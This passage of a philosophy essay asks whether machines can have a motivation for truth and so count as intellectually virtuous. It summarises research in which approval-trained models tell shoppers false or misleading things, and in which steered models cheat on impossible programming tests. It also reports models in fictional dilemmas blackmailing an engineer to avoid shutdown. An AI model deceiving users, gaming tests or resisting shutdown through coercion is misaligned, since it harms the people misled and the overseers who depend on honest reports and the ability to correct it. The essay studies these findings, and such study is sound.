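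A reliabilist can also prefer Ruth. Martin is fair to both sides because his manager rewards it, and if a new manager liked confident, one-sided reports, he would write those instead. Ruth would probably keep being fair. The two are equally reliable in their present office, but Ruth would be reliable in more offices. On this explanation, her motive is valuable because it keeps her methods the same when the rewards change.

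To find out whether the motive matters for any other reason, suppose that every manager Martin ever has will admire balance, so that he is as dependable as Ruth for the rest of his career. Anyone who still thinks less of him as an inquirer must value the motive for its own sake, as Baehr does, while anyone who no longer does was worried only about his dependability. The difference matters for machines because engineers might be able to build a system that considered both sides regardless of who was watching or what they rewarded. That would satisfy someone who was worried only about dependability, but not someone who values the motive for its own sake.

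The remaining complaint about Martin is at least partly moral. He lets his manager believe that he cares about the school when he doesn't, and people may dislike this more than anything about how he thinks.

The same doubt about motives can arise with a machine. Zharov (2026), in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, considers a language model that has to pass as a person in Turing's imitation game. Saying "I don't know" at the right moment may help it pass, since people sometimes admit ignorance. The judge can't tell an honest admission from a convincing performance. Zharov concludes that imitated virtues differ from real ones in motive, transparency and accountability. But the game is a special case because it rewards deception. A model that learns to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer is more like Martin, who gives an accurate report for the sake of a reward.

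### Open-mindedness and kindness

Responsibilists can turn these cases into an argument that machines are no better placed for intellectual virtue than for moral virtue:

1. Kindness requires concern for other people, so helpful behaviour without that concern isn't kindness.
2. Open-mindedness requires concern for truth, so even-handed behaviour without that concern isn't open-mindedness.
3. Nobody has shown that machines have either concern.
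4. Therefore open-mindedness is no easier to ascribe to a machine than kindness.

This parity argument covers only character traits. It doesn't apply to a good memory, which doesn't seem to require caring about anything. The conclusion also goes further than premise 3 allows, since two unproved claims can be unequally likely. There might be better evidence that a machine cares about truth than that it cares about people. Premises 1 and 2 do support the claim that intellectual and moral virtues have the same kind of condition.

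Premise 2 is the more controversial premise. Marchal and colleagues, as functionalists, would reject it. The two premises also differ in a way that doesn't depend on functionalism, because an ulterior motive rules out kindness more clearly than it rules out carefulness. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday only to get into her will isn't kind, but an accountant who checks every figure three times only because her clients pay for accuracy does seem careful.

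Zagzebski could reply that the accountant does want the truth about her clients' money, even if she wants it for her fee. That is reasonable, but it weakens premise 2, which now requires only that an inquirer want the truth, whatever the reason. The nephew also wants his aunt to be happy, but wanting that for just any reason isn't enough for kindness. So even if both virtues require a motive, kindness may require a purer one, in which case intellectual virtue would keep some of its supposed advantage.

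### Competence without love

Sosa thinks the virtues that make up knowledge require "not love but competence". Sylvan reports his point that hedge fund managers, waste disposal engineers and their receptionists learn a great deal in a working day, although they want most of what they learn only because it is useful. Sosa also imagines an assassin who wants to know where his victim is only so that he can kill him. The assassin can search carefully or carelessly, and if he searches well he ends up with knowledge.

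These cases are strong evidence that knowledge doesn't require loving truth for its own sake, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require wanting the truth at all, since the assassin wants the right address. They would also count against the definition used by Fierro and colleagues, which allows only truthfulness as a motive.

Other critics describe people who gain knowledge with no apparent desire for it. In William Alston's example, a person happens to glimpse a red book on a table and so knows that it is there. In Greco's, a pedestrian looks left and sees a truck coming. Brogaard answers that the pedestrian did want to know whether anything was coming, or she wouldn't have looked. Brogaard adds the case of a driver who takes her usual exit without noticing. The driver has no desire to find out what she is doing, and she doesn't know that she is taking the exit.

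This answer works less well for the red book, since nobody was looking for it. Zagzebski also answers that a person can know something without having the full virtue, if she has the right motivation and does what a virtuous person would do. Virtuous people trust their eyes unless they have a reason not to, so children and animals can know things this way too. Sylvan thinks this leaves Zagzebski with a dilemma. If a belief needs a real virtuous motive, the red book is a counterexample. If it only has to match what a virtuous person would believe, it is unclear why that imaginary person's virtue should explain anything.

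Sosa does count traits like open-mindedness as auxiliary virtues, which help a person use her reliable abilities. Someone may need persistence to open a locked box, but she learns what is inside by sight. Ohlhorst applies this idea to the chatbot that checked its answers against an encyclopedia. Checking made its answers more reliable, so the habit could be an auxiliary virtue whether or not the chatbot cared about the truth. Martin's habit of hearing both sides would qualify for the same reason.

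Calling such traits "auxiliary" may understate their role. If ten historians with equally good eyesight read the same forged letter, and only one detects the forgery because she is patient enough to compare its spelling with that of 300 other letters, her patience explains the discovery better than her eyesight does. Baehr has argued along these lines that character traits can meet the reliabilist's own conditions for a virtue. But this argument counts patience as a virtue because it helps people reach the truth, so it doesn't answer someone who thinks the virtue must include a love of truth.

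Heather Battaly accepts both views, holding that some qualities are virtues because of their good effects and others because of their good motives. Ohlhorst reaches a similar position through psychology, assigning reliabilist virtues to fast, automatic thinking and responsibilist virtues to slow, deliberate thinking. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* extends this to machines, arguing that a competent AI system would need both. A thinker with only reliabilist virtues would be limited to the contexts in which it was reliable, and one with only responsibilist virtues would waste time sorting raw data.

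That abstract describes the second kind as deliberate thinking that works excellently, including solving problems and monitoring other processes. It doesn't mention a love of truth, so a machine could have responsibilist virtues in this sense but not in Zagzebski's. If Battaly is right, the original argument should conclude only that one kind of intellectual virtue is easier to ascribe to AI than moral virtue.

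### Whether reliabilists need a motive too

Brogaard argues that Sosa and Greco must themselves accept a motive for truth. Sosa now recognises a grade of knowledge above reflective knowledge, called knowing full well, which requires a person to judge competently how likely she is to be wrong. For example, at dusk she may know full well that she sees a car but should suspend judgement about whether it is black or dark blue. Sosa says this requires conscientiousness, a character trait that prevents negligent and reckless judgements, but not a love of truth. Brogaard agrees that it doesn't require a love of truth, but thinks it requires a desire for truth, if only as a means to something else.

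One of Brogaard's arguments draws on Sosa's view that when someone knows full well, her success is attributable to her as her own doing. Brogaard interprets this using the philosopher Gary Watson's view that conduct is attributable to an agent if it expresses ends that she has adopted as her own. A woman who doesn't care whether a rumour is true, or who secretly hopes that it is false, hasn't adopted the end of believing the truth about it. If she ends up with a true belief, that success isn't attributable to her in Watson's sense.

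The other argument compares two pilots. Harry and his co-pilot are both supposed to look at the fuel tank before take-off, but Harry is in a hurry and just asks his co-pilot, who truthfully says that it is full. Sally also just asks, but on her plane looking at the tank is the co-pilot's job. Harry and Sally have the same evidence and are both right. Brogaard holds that only Sally knows full well, because Harry recklessly ignored the risk of a false judgement. Brogaard says that caring about that risk implies caring about judging truly.

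Greco's account already includes motive, since he ties knowledge to the dispositions people show when they want the truth. This lets him address the case of Maud, an imaginary clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable. She correctly believes that the president is in New York, but she ignores a mass of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. Greco says that she doesn't know where the president is, because she formed her belief irresponsibly.

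A reliabilist can more easily resist the argument from the pilots. Perhaps Harry lacked a habit rather than a desire. An automatic system that always made both checks, and refused to take off if either was missing, would avoid his mistake without caring about anything. Brogaard would answer that such a system isn't conscientious, just as a person who tells the truth only for fear of being caught isn't honest. But a reliabilist who doubts that character traits require motives will also doubt this answer.

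The argument from credit is harder for Sosa to resist, since he himself speaks of attributability. Even so, it applies only to the higher grades of knowledge and not to animal knowledge, which is the grade a tumour classifier most plausibly has. Greco concedes more, because his condition applies to all knowledge.

### Respect for truth

Sylvan accepts Sosa's objections to Zagzebski but remains a responsibilist. He replaces the love of truth with respect for truth, and borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is a high opinion of something, and recognition respect, which is giving it appropriate weight when deciding what to do or think. A footballer who thinks the offside rule is silly but times her runs to obey it has recognition respect for the rule. A hedge fund manager who would rather be sailing but follows the evidence about a company likewise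 has recognition respect for truth.

On this view, Martin's belief about the school may be as good as Ruth's. He collected the figures to please his manager, but once he had them he believed what they supported. We can criticise only how he chooses to inquire, and Sylvan doubts that this choice is a matter of epistemic virtue. He finds something morally virtuous in open-mindedness, but points out that people can have justified beliefs without it. If he is right, the parity argument compares kindness with a trait that may be partly moral, so it is less surprising that both require a good motive.

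Sylvan's standard requires a believer to give weight to evidence but not to love truth, so a machine might meet that part of it. But he also says that terms like "conscientious" apply only to subjects capable of epistemic responsibility. And he holds that a justified belief has to respond to facts the believer has access to, for instance by seeing or remembering them, and he favours conscious access. This is how he explains what is missing in clairvoyants, and in people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they aren't aware of seeing. A machine without awareness might lack the same thing. Sylvan's standard therefore still demands awareness, which premise 3 of the original argument also denies to machines.

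### Answering for an assertion

In *The Testimony Gap*, Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady (2025) base a similar parity claim on responsibility instead of motive. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that a machine can't be morally responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if so, it can't be responsible for what it tells people either, because making an assertion is an action.

They take their account of assertion from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his view, a person who asserts something commits herself to defending it, accepting what follows from it, and acting accordingly. If she says a pan is made entirely of copper, she has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of leaving, hasn't grasped what he is saying.

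Brandom describes a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot hasn't asserted anything or committed itself to anything. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like these squawks. An output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. A doctor who has watched a diagnostic system for years might vouch for its outputs without being able to explain how it works, but she then has to answer for its mistakes.

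The argument depends on Brandom's theory, and philosophers who explain meaning differently can hold that a machine's sentence is meaningful and true even if nobody takes responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady also mention that ChatGPT could say how "red" relates to other colours but couldn't stop at a red light. This point is weaker now that AI agents act on their own reports, for example by finding a fault in a program and repairing it. But better behaviour wouldn't satisfy Sparrow and Flenady, because they think that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and that people recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, which machines lack.

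If they are right, machines lack the intellectual virtues, such as honesty in testimony, that involve vouching for what one says. Their argument is weaker against virtues like good memory, which don't involve telling anyone anything. It also doesn't challenge premise 2, since they accept that an observer can find out over time whether a machine's outputs match the facts.

### Traits that somebody else installed

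Zagzebski's definition also requires a virtue to be acquired, which is another obstacle for machines. Robert Nozick imagined a transformation machine that could turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. Alvarez-Abarejo, writing about students who rely on AI rather than about how AI is trained, argues that using such a machine would be a form of cheating and couldn't make anyone virtuous. The user would deserve no credit, because she hadn't struggled against temptation or practised for years, and the new trait might not be deeply rooted in her character.

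An AI system's traits are also the work of other people, but not all of these objections apply to it. The charge of cheating applies to a person who could have practised but chose a short cut, and a model doesn't choose to be trained. Testers can investigate whether a trait is deeply rooted by checking whether it persists in new situations and under pressure. The objection about credit is the strongest, since a model did nothing to deserve its training.

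But a person can have a trait without deserving credit for it. A girl whose parents welcomed every question at dinner may grow up open-minded with little effort. She is no less open-minded than a friend who had to overcome a dogmatic upbringing, though people may admire the friend more. Battaly has defended a kind of intellectual virtue that fits this case. It requires good motives but doesn't require a person to be responsible for acquiring them.

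Donald Davidson's Swampman is a more extreme case. He is an exact copy of a man, formed when lightning strikes a swamp, and he has never learned anything. Brogaard is inclined to deny that Swampman knows what the original man knows. It seems harder to deny that Swampman is open-minded if, on his first morning, he listens to a stranger's objection because he wants to know whether it is right.

Mueller's theory supports this judgement. On the traditional view, an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous trait. Mueller reverses the order, so that an act is virtuous if the agent's main motive is truth, and an agent has the trait if she acts this way in enough of the relevant situations. Traits can then be narrow, so someone may be conscientious about Camus but careless about Foucault. One of Mueller's examples is Thomas Egerton, who bought the rights to *Pride and Prejudice* when women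 writers faced prejudice. Mueller calls this an open-minded act even though Egerton wasn't open-minded about women's writing in general. The example is odd because a publisher has an obvious financial motive, and Mueller's definition requires the main motive to be truth.

If acts come first, a machine could do something open-minded without a long history or a settled character, but it would still need the motive. Mueller describes a virtue as two connected dispositions, one to be motivated by truth and one to act as the virtue requires, and compares acquiring it to strengthening connections in a neural network. Mueller intends the comparison for human minds, but it suggests that gradual training is not in itself the wrong way to acquire a virtue. Training can clearly strengthen a system's tendency to reconsider its answer when it meets a good objection, but it is much less clear whether training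 can produce the motivation for truth.

Even if it could, someone might ask whether the motive was really the machine's own. One test, which doesn't depend on the motive's history, is whether an agent resists losing the trait. An open-minded woman would refuse a pill that would make her dogmatic, and so would a customer of Nozick's transformation machine if it had worked. A language model might not resist retraining that made it dogmatic. But developers have good reasons to want their systems to accept correction, so a model could fail this test because of its design rather than because its concern for truth was shallow.

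## What a motivation for truth could be in a machine

A motivation for truth is a standing concern to reach truth and avoid error, which guides how someone inquires. To see what would count as this motivation in a machine, suppose four railway stations each have a system that tells passengers when the next train will arrive.

One train station has a departure board that engineers connected to the signals so that it would show the right times. A second has a chatbot whose developers rewarded it in training for answers that matched the actual arrivals. A third has a chatbot with something inside it that makes it check again when two timetables conflict and admit when it has no information, on any subject and even when passengers would prefer another answer. A fourth has a system that does all this and also minds being wrong.

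| Candidate | What it requires | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being built to output truths | Designers made the system in order to give true answers | The design, and a good record of true answers |
| A training objective that rewards truth | In training, true answers earned more than false ones | The scoring rule, and evidence that nothing else earned the same reward |
| An internal state that steers behaviour towards truth | Something inside the system makes it check, doubt and correct itself in many situations | Changing the state changes these habits, and the habits survive a change of incentives |
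| A felt concern for truth | The system also experiences caring about truth | Nothing that people agree on, since there is no accepted test for experience in machines |

The candidates for a motivation for truth range from least to most demanding, but a system can have a more demanding one without the less demanding ones. Some people, for example, care about truth though nobody designed them to output truths.

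### Programmed to pursue truth

Van Eyghen defends a version of the least demanding candidate. He asks what follows if people define virtue, belief and bias by function, and he leaves open whether they should. On such a definition, a machine has a virtue if it consistently behaves much as a virtuous person would. An algorithm is open-minded, for example, if it takes many sources into account. Developers already have procedures that penalise an algorithm for being too certain or for settling on an answer too soon.

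Van Eyghen has more difficulty with motivation. People usually think of it as a mental state, such as a desire to find the truth together with a belief that truth matters, and he says that present computers have no such states. But if being motivated only means having a reason to act in a certain way, he thinks algorithms qualify. Their reason for pursuing truth is that people programmed them to.

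This uses "reason" loosely. A road sign points towards the harbour because the council put it up that way. That explains where it points, but the sign has no reason of its own for pointing there.

Functionalism doesn't support this step either. Functionalists define a state by what it does, and having been programmed is a fact about a system's past. A motivation for truth makes people reread a puzzling letter or ring a second witness, so a functionalist should look for something in the machine that has similar effects. A machine could have it whatever its programmers intended, or lack it despite their best efforts. The tumour classifier's developers, for example, rewarded correct diagnoses, but it learned to look for blue pen marks.

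The argument also depends on what the programmers were trying to do. Van Eyghen mainly has in mind algorithms that classify and calculate, and many of these are fairly described as "programmed to find the truth". He sets aside text generators such as ChatGPT because he thinks they only summarise existing information. Language models have since proved new theorems, so there is no longer a good reason to leave them out. But developers first train a language model to predict text, and if a system's reasons come from its training, that is the model's earliest reason. A good predictor repeats common mistakes, so if nine web pages in ten say that Vikings wore horned helmets, the model will probably say so too.

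### Trained to win approval

Developers then usually train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model.

*The Polite Liar* argues that this method makes a system indifferent to truth. Raters like answers that are complete, polished and confident, and they mark down "I don't know". A chatbot with no access to shipping records will therefore say that a parcel should arrive in three to five working days, because that sounds more helpful than admitting it can't tell. The paper borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. Frankfurt contrasts this with lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.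 According to *The Polite Liar*, a system can produce bullshit without intending anything if its rewards depend on the impression it makes and not on whether its statements are true.

Training on human approval partly rewards truth, because someone who asks for the capital of Canada and gets "Toronto" will often notice and mark the answer down. The reward disappears where raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, which is also where people most need help. The training on checkable answers described earlier rewards truth directly, though mostly in mathematics and programming.

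*The Polite Liar* makes the more useful point that a system can have an accurate estimate of its own reliability and do nothing with it. Suppose a model answers 50 questions, assigns each answer a 70% chance of being right, and gets 35 right. Its internal estimates match its accuracy exactly. But if every reply begins "The answer is", a reader who believes them all will be wrong 15 times without warning. The model then lacks something closer to a motive than to information, and researchers have found a way to measure something of this sort.

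### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare what a language model claims with how confident it is. To find its confidence in a statement, they put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gives to the answer. This is p, a number from 0 to 1. They then record whether the model, in its ordinary reply, claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

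BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average confidence in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average confidence in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its confidences, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between confidence and claim is r. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its confidence, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on it.

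Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in five statements and 0.1 in five others, so σ is 0.4. If it asserts the likely five and denies the unlikely five, then r = (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If it denies only one of the unlikely five and asserts the other nine statements, r falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to about 0.67. If it denies the likely five and asserts the unlikely five, r is −1 and the index is 0 again. A systematic liar therefore scores as low as an honest speaker, as Frankfurt's account implies, and only the sign of r distinguishes them.

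Liang and colleagues used 1,200 shopping scenarios to study the effects of training on approval. In each scenario, a customer asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant has a table of features for three products, such as televisions, but the customer sees only the prices. Each scenario came in three versions. In one the cheapest product has the feature, in another it doesn't, and in the third the table doesn't include that information. They tested two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for user satisfaction. The figures below show how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

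| What the assistant's table says about the feature | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, a model replied that the listing didn't specify the panel type for two of the three sets. After training, it said that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Evaluators gave the trained model's answers top marks more than 80% of the time.

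The model's confidence changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that it became not so much confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it". This is useful evidence that accuracy and something like a motive can be separate in a machine. A tester who asked only the multiple-choice questions might have thought the model had changed little, although a customer would have noticed the problem on opening the box.

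The experiment is a hard case because the customers had no way of checking what they were told. It also used two small models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues report that the misalignment fell drastically when they simulated what would happen after the conversation and collected feedback only then. This fits the same reading, because approval from people who have found out what they bought is much closer to a reward for truth.

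The index is also limited as a test of motivation because it could miss paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. The researchers estimate that paltering did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices after training as before, though the volunteers who labelled such answers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

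The index also concerns what a speaker tells other people. An estate agent might badly want to know everything that is wrong with a house, and have the roof and the drains inspected, but then tell each buyer whatever will sell it. He would have a high index and a strong motivation to find out the truth, but no concern to share it. Intellectual virtue includes both that motivation and that concern, and a machine might have either one alone.

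### Rules of conduct in place of a motive

If nobody can establish that a machine cares about truth, developers might ask for something easier to check. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposes this for AI systems that give advice on matters such as health and money. He argues that reliability is not enough for an adviser, because advice is meant to give people reasons and not just to cause them to act. People might also want an adviser to be trustworthy, which he takes to mean having goodwill and considering everything that bears on the client's good, or credible, which means knowing the field and being truthful. A mortgage broker who explains the interest rates accurately is credible. If she also asks whether her client can bear to live far from his children, she is acting as a trustworthy adviser would.

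Truthfulness in this sense is an orientation towards truth, and Löschke thinks AI systems don't care about anything. He therefore replaces it with three rules, which he hopes are close enough to the ordinary idea:

- The system must not nudge people towards a particular course of action.
- It must not tell them what they want to hear.
- It must not pretend to expertise, so it has to mark its fields clearly and say where it has no reliable information.

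The shopping assistant broke at least the last two when it praised the screens of televisions it had no information about. One advantage is that testers can check for such breaches without settling anything about the machine's inner life. People treat human professions the same way. An auditor's clients can't inspect her motives, so her profession sets a code of conduct and penalties for breaking it.

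A list of rules covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. Suppose an AI adviser has rules against nudging, flattering and pretending. It answers a question about a pension in 40 accurate paragraphs and mentions the large exit fee in the 33rd, which breaks none of those rules. Someone who cared whether her client learned the truth would move the fee to the top without a rule telling her to. Developers can add a fourth rule about burying important facts, and a fifth after another failure, but with each new rule they are approximating her concern that the client learn the truth.

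Löschke offers the rules as a standard for credible advice and doesn't say that following them is a virtue. Whether or not people should defer to human experts, he thinks they should treat a machine's advice as one consideration among others, because otherwise they would lose meaningful control. So even a machine that followed all three rules would not get the deference that some philosophers think human experts deserve.

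### Looking inside the machine

The most interesting candidate is an internal state that steers a system towards truth. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that language models have anything like it. One of the seven differences they list between human and machine judgement, the Motivation fault, is that emotions, goals and values guide people's judgements, whereas a language model has no intrinsic aims and "does not care about truth". In their view, training on human feedback only adjusts the model's statistical tendencies, so that it behaves as if it had preferences.

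If this means that models have no feelings, it may be right, though nobody has shown it. The claim that nothing in them functions as a motive needs more support. One can also describe human learning as the adjustment of connections between cells, and nobody infers from this that people have no motives. A functionalist would ask whether the adjustments produced a state that functions as a motive, and answering that requires investigating the particular model.

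Even in humans, having motives is different from having a motivation for truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention fear of death and the wish to leave a legacy among the motives that guide people's judgement. A scientist who strongly wants a theory to bear her name may well be slower to see that the theory is false.

The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier show how an investigation might go. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took 171 emotion words and had the model write stories in which a character feels each emotion. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activity. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked on something else, a technique called steering.

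Several of these patterns affected how truthful the model was with users. In one case a user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that the user test this by painting something specific, dating it, sealing it in front of a witness and waiting. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" pattern, the model told the user not to fear their gift. Strengthening "happy" or "calm" also made flattery more common. Weakening these patterns reduced flattery but made the model harsher, so the researchers had not found a control that only makes it more truthful.

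The "desperate" pattern had a larger effect. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, so it could either report this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the pattern and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one task it had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The steered model found that most of the test lists were evenly spaced and used a shortcut formula after checking only ten numbers, so it would have given wrong totals for many other lists. Nothing in its written reasoning sounded desperate, so a tester who read only the text would have missed the pattern's influence.

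These results are evidence that a language model contains something that could function as a motive. They don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a motivation for truth, since the patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues steered mostly led it away from truth or made it ruder. But researchers could use the same method to look for a concern for truth. Suppose they found that strengthening a pattern made a model check more sources and admit ignorance more often, and that weakening it made the model bluff more. That would be good evidence of a state that steers the model towards truth.

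Zare discusses four stricter conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for ascribing beliefs to language models: use, uniformity, coherence and accuracy. Use means the state really affects what the model does. Uniformity means researchers can detect the state by one method across different subjects, so a pattern that appeared in questions about chemistry but not tax would fail. Coherence includes giving the same result when someone rewords the question. For emotions, Zare finds strong evidence only of use, and only in the weak sense that the state has some effect on behaviour.

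Zare points out that accuracy has no direct counterpart in an emotion, because fear isn't true or false. Accuracy doesn't apply directly to a motive either, but researchers would still need to show that the motive aims at truth and not at something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding careful or agreeing with experts. They could test this with cases where the experts are wrong and the model has the data to find out.

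A motivation is also a standing concern, and the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to be short-lived. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news stays sad through a cheerful conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a language model can reactivate the same pattern by looking back over the conversation. This may be enough for a standing concern. A proofreader's concern for accuracy isn't active while she eats her lunch, but it is a standing concern because it returns whenever she picks up a page.

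*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a 2026 paper, accepts that the patterns change what the model writes, but finds mixed evidence that they have the other effects of an emotion. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. A frightened deer stops grazing, listens, and bolts at a sound it would normally ignore. One could apply the same test to a concern for truth. If it only added cautious phrases to a model's answers, it would be a poor candidate for a motive. It should also affect which documents the model opens and how long it works before it answers.

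None of this would show that a model feels anything, although Zare argues that researchers can study how internal states are organised without first settling whether the model experiences them. Someone who thinks only felt concern is a real motive will regard even a perfect result as irrelevant. She then has to explain how she knows that her colleagues care about truth, since she judges them by what they say and do. Presumably she would answer that they resemble her in body and history, and that a machine doesn't.

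### Whether a trained concern lasts

A state that steers a model towards truth would be a weak sort of motive if it disappeared in unfamiliar situations. Some developers now try to train values that last. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Researchers can test whether such training produces anything lasting.

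In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Across three kinds of dilemma, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the unethical option 22% of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

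They then trained the model on conversations in which people ask it for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This worked about as well as the best training on cases like the test, with roughly one twenty-eighth of the material, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Those results would be expected if the model had learned something more general than a habit of refusing to blackmail engineers. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

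Other results are less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A man who kept his promises only when people called him David would not have a settled character. The researchers suggest that a model plays the role of Claude without fully attaching to it, which leaves it unclear whether the trained values belong to the model or only to the role.

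They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in a training environment that rewarded cheating. A lasting concern for truth most needs to withstand that kind of incentive. Martin, who investigated the school to please his manager, would have changed his methods for a manager with different tastes. *Machine Bullshit* describes a milder change of incentives. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, made considerably more unverified claims when a prompt told them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's.

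Two models can even learn different values from the same training in how to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different specifications of their values, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. What the models learned from the examples depended on which specification they had been trained on. Similarly, two people might take the same course on fair reporting, and one might think it was about truth while the other thought it was about pleasing managers. Their work might look the same until a case came up that the course hadn't covered.

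Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved a model's score on that test but did not reduce its misbehaviour on separate audits. They also can't rule out that a model would still take harmful action in situations they didn't test. Lasting values therefore seem possible to some degree, but developers can't assume a model has them, and a good score on a test similar to the training is weak evidence that it does.

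Most of this evidence concerns moral conduct, such as refusing to blackmail or sabotage. Researchers have also trained models to be more honest. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude, working on its own, had trained small models to do better on benchmarks of failures such as deception and flattery. But a better score on a flattery benchmark could come from a concern for truth or from a habit of disagreeing with people. To tell these apart, a tester might include users who are right. A model that cares about truth should agree with them as readily as it corrects users who are wrong.

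### Whether the same test must allow moral motives

Suppose a functionalist decides that a system has a motivation for truth if an internal state makes it check its answers, admit ignorance and correct mistakes, on many subjects and under changing incentives. She can test for concern about other people in the same way, by looking for a state that makes the system notice when someone is in difficulty, help, and put right any harm it has done, again in many situations and when helping brings no reward. Functional states need not be directed at truth, so if she accepts that a system could have the first motive, she must accept that one could have the second.

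Löschke's proposal also treats the two motives alike. He replaces an adviser's truthfulness with rules of conduct and accepts alignment with ethical values as a similar substitute for goodwill. If a developer accepts a substitute for one motive because machines can't care, the same reason applies to the other.

The functionalist might answer that kindness requires wanting another person's good for its own sake, while someone can inquire carefully with an ulterior motive. That would make the moral test harder to pass, but it would still be a functional test. A tester can check whether a system helps people only for approval by arranging for it to lose approval when it helps, then seeing whether it still does. The two tests differ in kind only if the functionalist insists that moral concern must be felt. She would then have given up functionalism about moral motivation and would need to explain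 why she keeps it for the motivation for truth.

A test that can ascribe both motives to machines may still find only one of them in a given machine. People can be devoted to truth and indifferent to their neighbours, or the reverse, and the "loving" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that warmth and truthfulness can conflict in a model too. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour the motive for truth. The shopping assistant's internal confidence often didn't match what it told customers. In a moral counterpart from Kutasov and colleagues' fictional dilemmas, a model noted that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead anyway. Both systems had the relevant information, but it didn't reliably guide what they did.

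## Holding both kinds of virtue to the same standard

A critic can object that the numbered argument sets a harder test for moral virtue than for intellectual virtue. Premise 1 relies on an outcome-based account of intellectual virtue, on which a trait is a virtue because of the good it regularly produces, but Premise 4 relies on a motive-based account of moral virtue, on which a trait is a virtue at least partly because of the motive it contains. Similarly, if a school passes pupils in mathematics for getting the right answers, but passes them in drama only if they also love the theatre, more pupils will probably pass mathematics, but this won't show that mathematics is the easier subject.

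With two accounts and two kinds of virtue, there are four standards that a machine might have to meet.

| | Intellectual virtue | Moral virtue |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based account | A stable disposition that regularly produces true beliefs, knowledge or understanding | A stable disposition that regularly makes people's lives go better |
| Motive-based account | A motivation for truth that guides how the machine inquires and, on some versions, regular success | A concern for people, such as kindness or fairness, that guides how the machine acts and, on some versions, regular success |

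The argument is a comparison of the top-left cell, where epistemic virtue requires no motive, with the bottom-right cell, where moral virtue requires one. But neither kind of virtue requires a motive in the top row, and both do in the bottom row. So if people use the same account for both kinds, moral virtue no longer has the extra condition that was supposed to make it harder for a machine to have.

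A defender could reply that the accounts of the two kinds of virtue needn't match. People reasonably judge an alarm clock by whether it goes off on time and a friend by much more than punctuality. But the defender still needs a reason to treat epistemic and moral virtues so differently. Feeling was one possible reason, though a doubtful one. Another possible reason is that an outcome-based account works for good memory but is wrong about kindness and courage.

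### Moral virtue as a trait that does good

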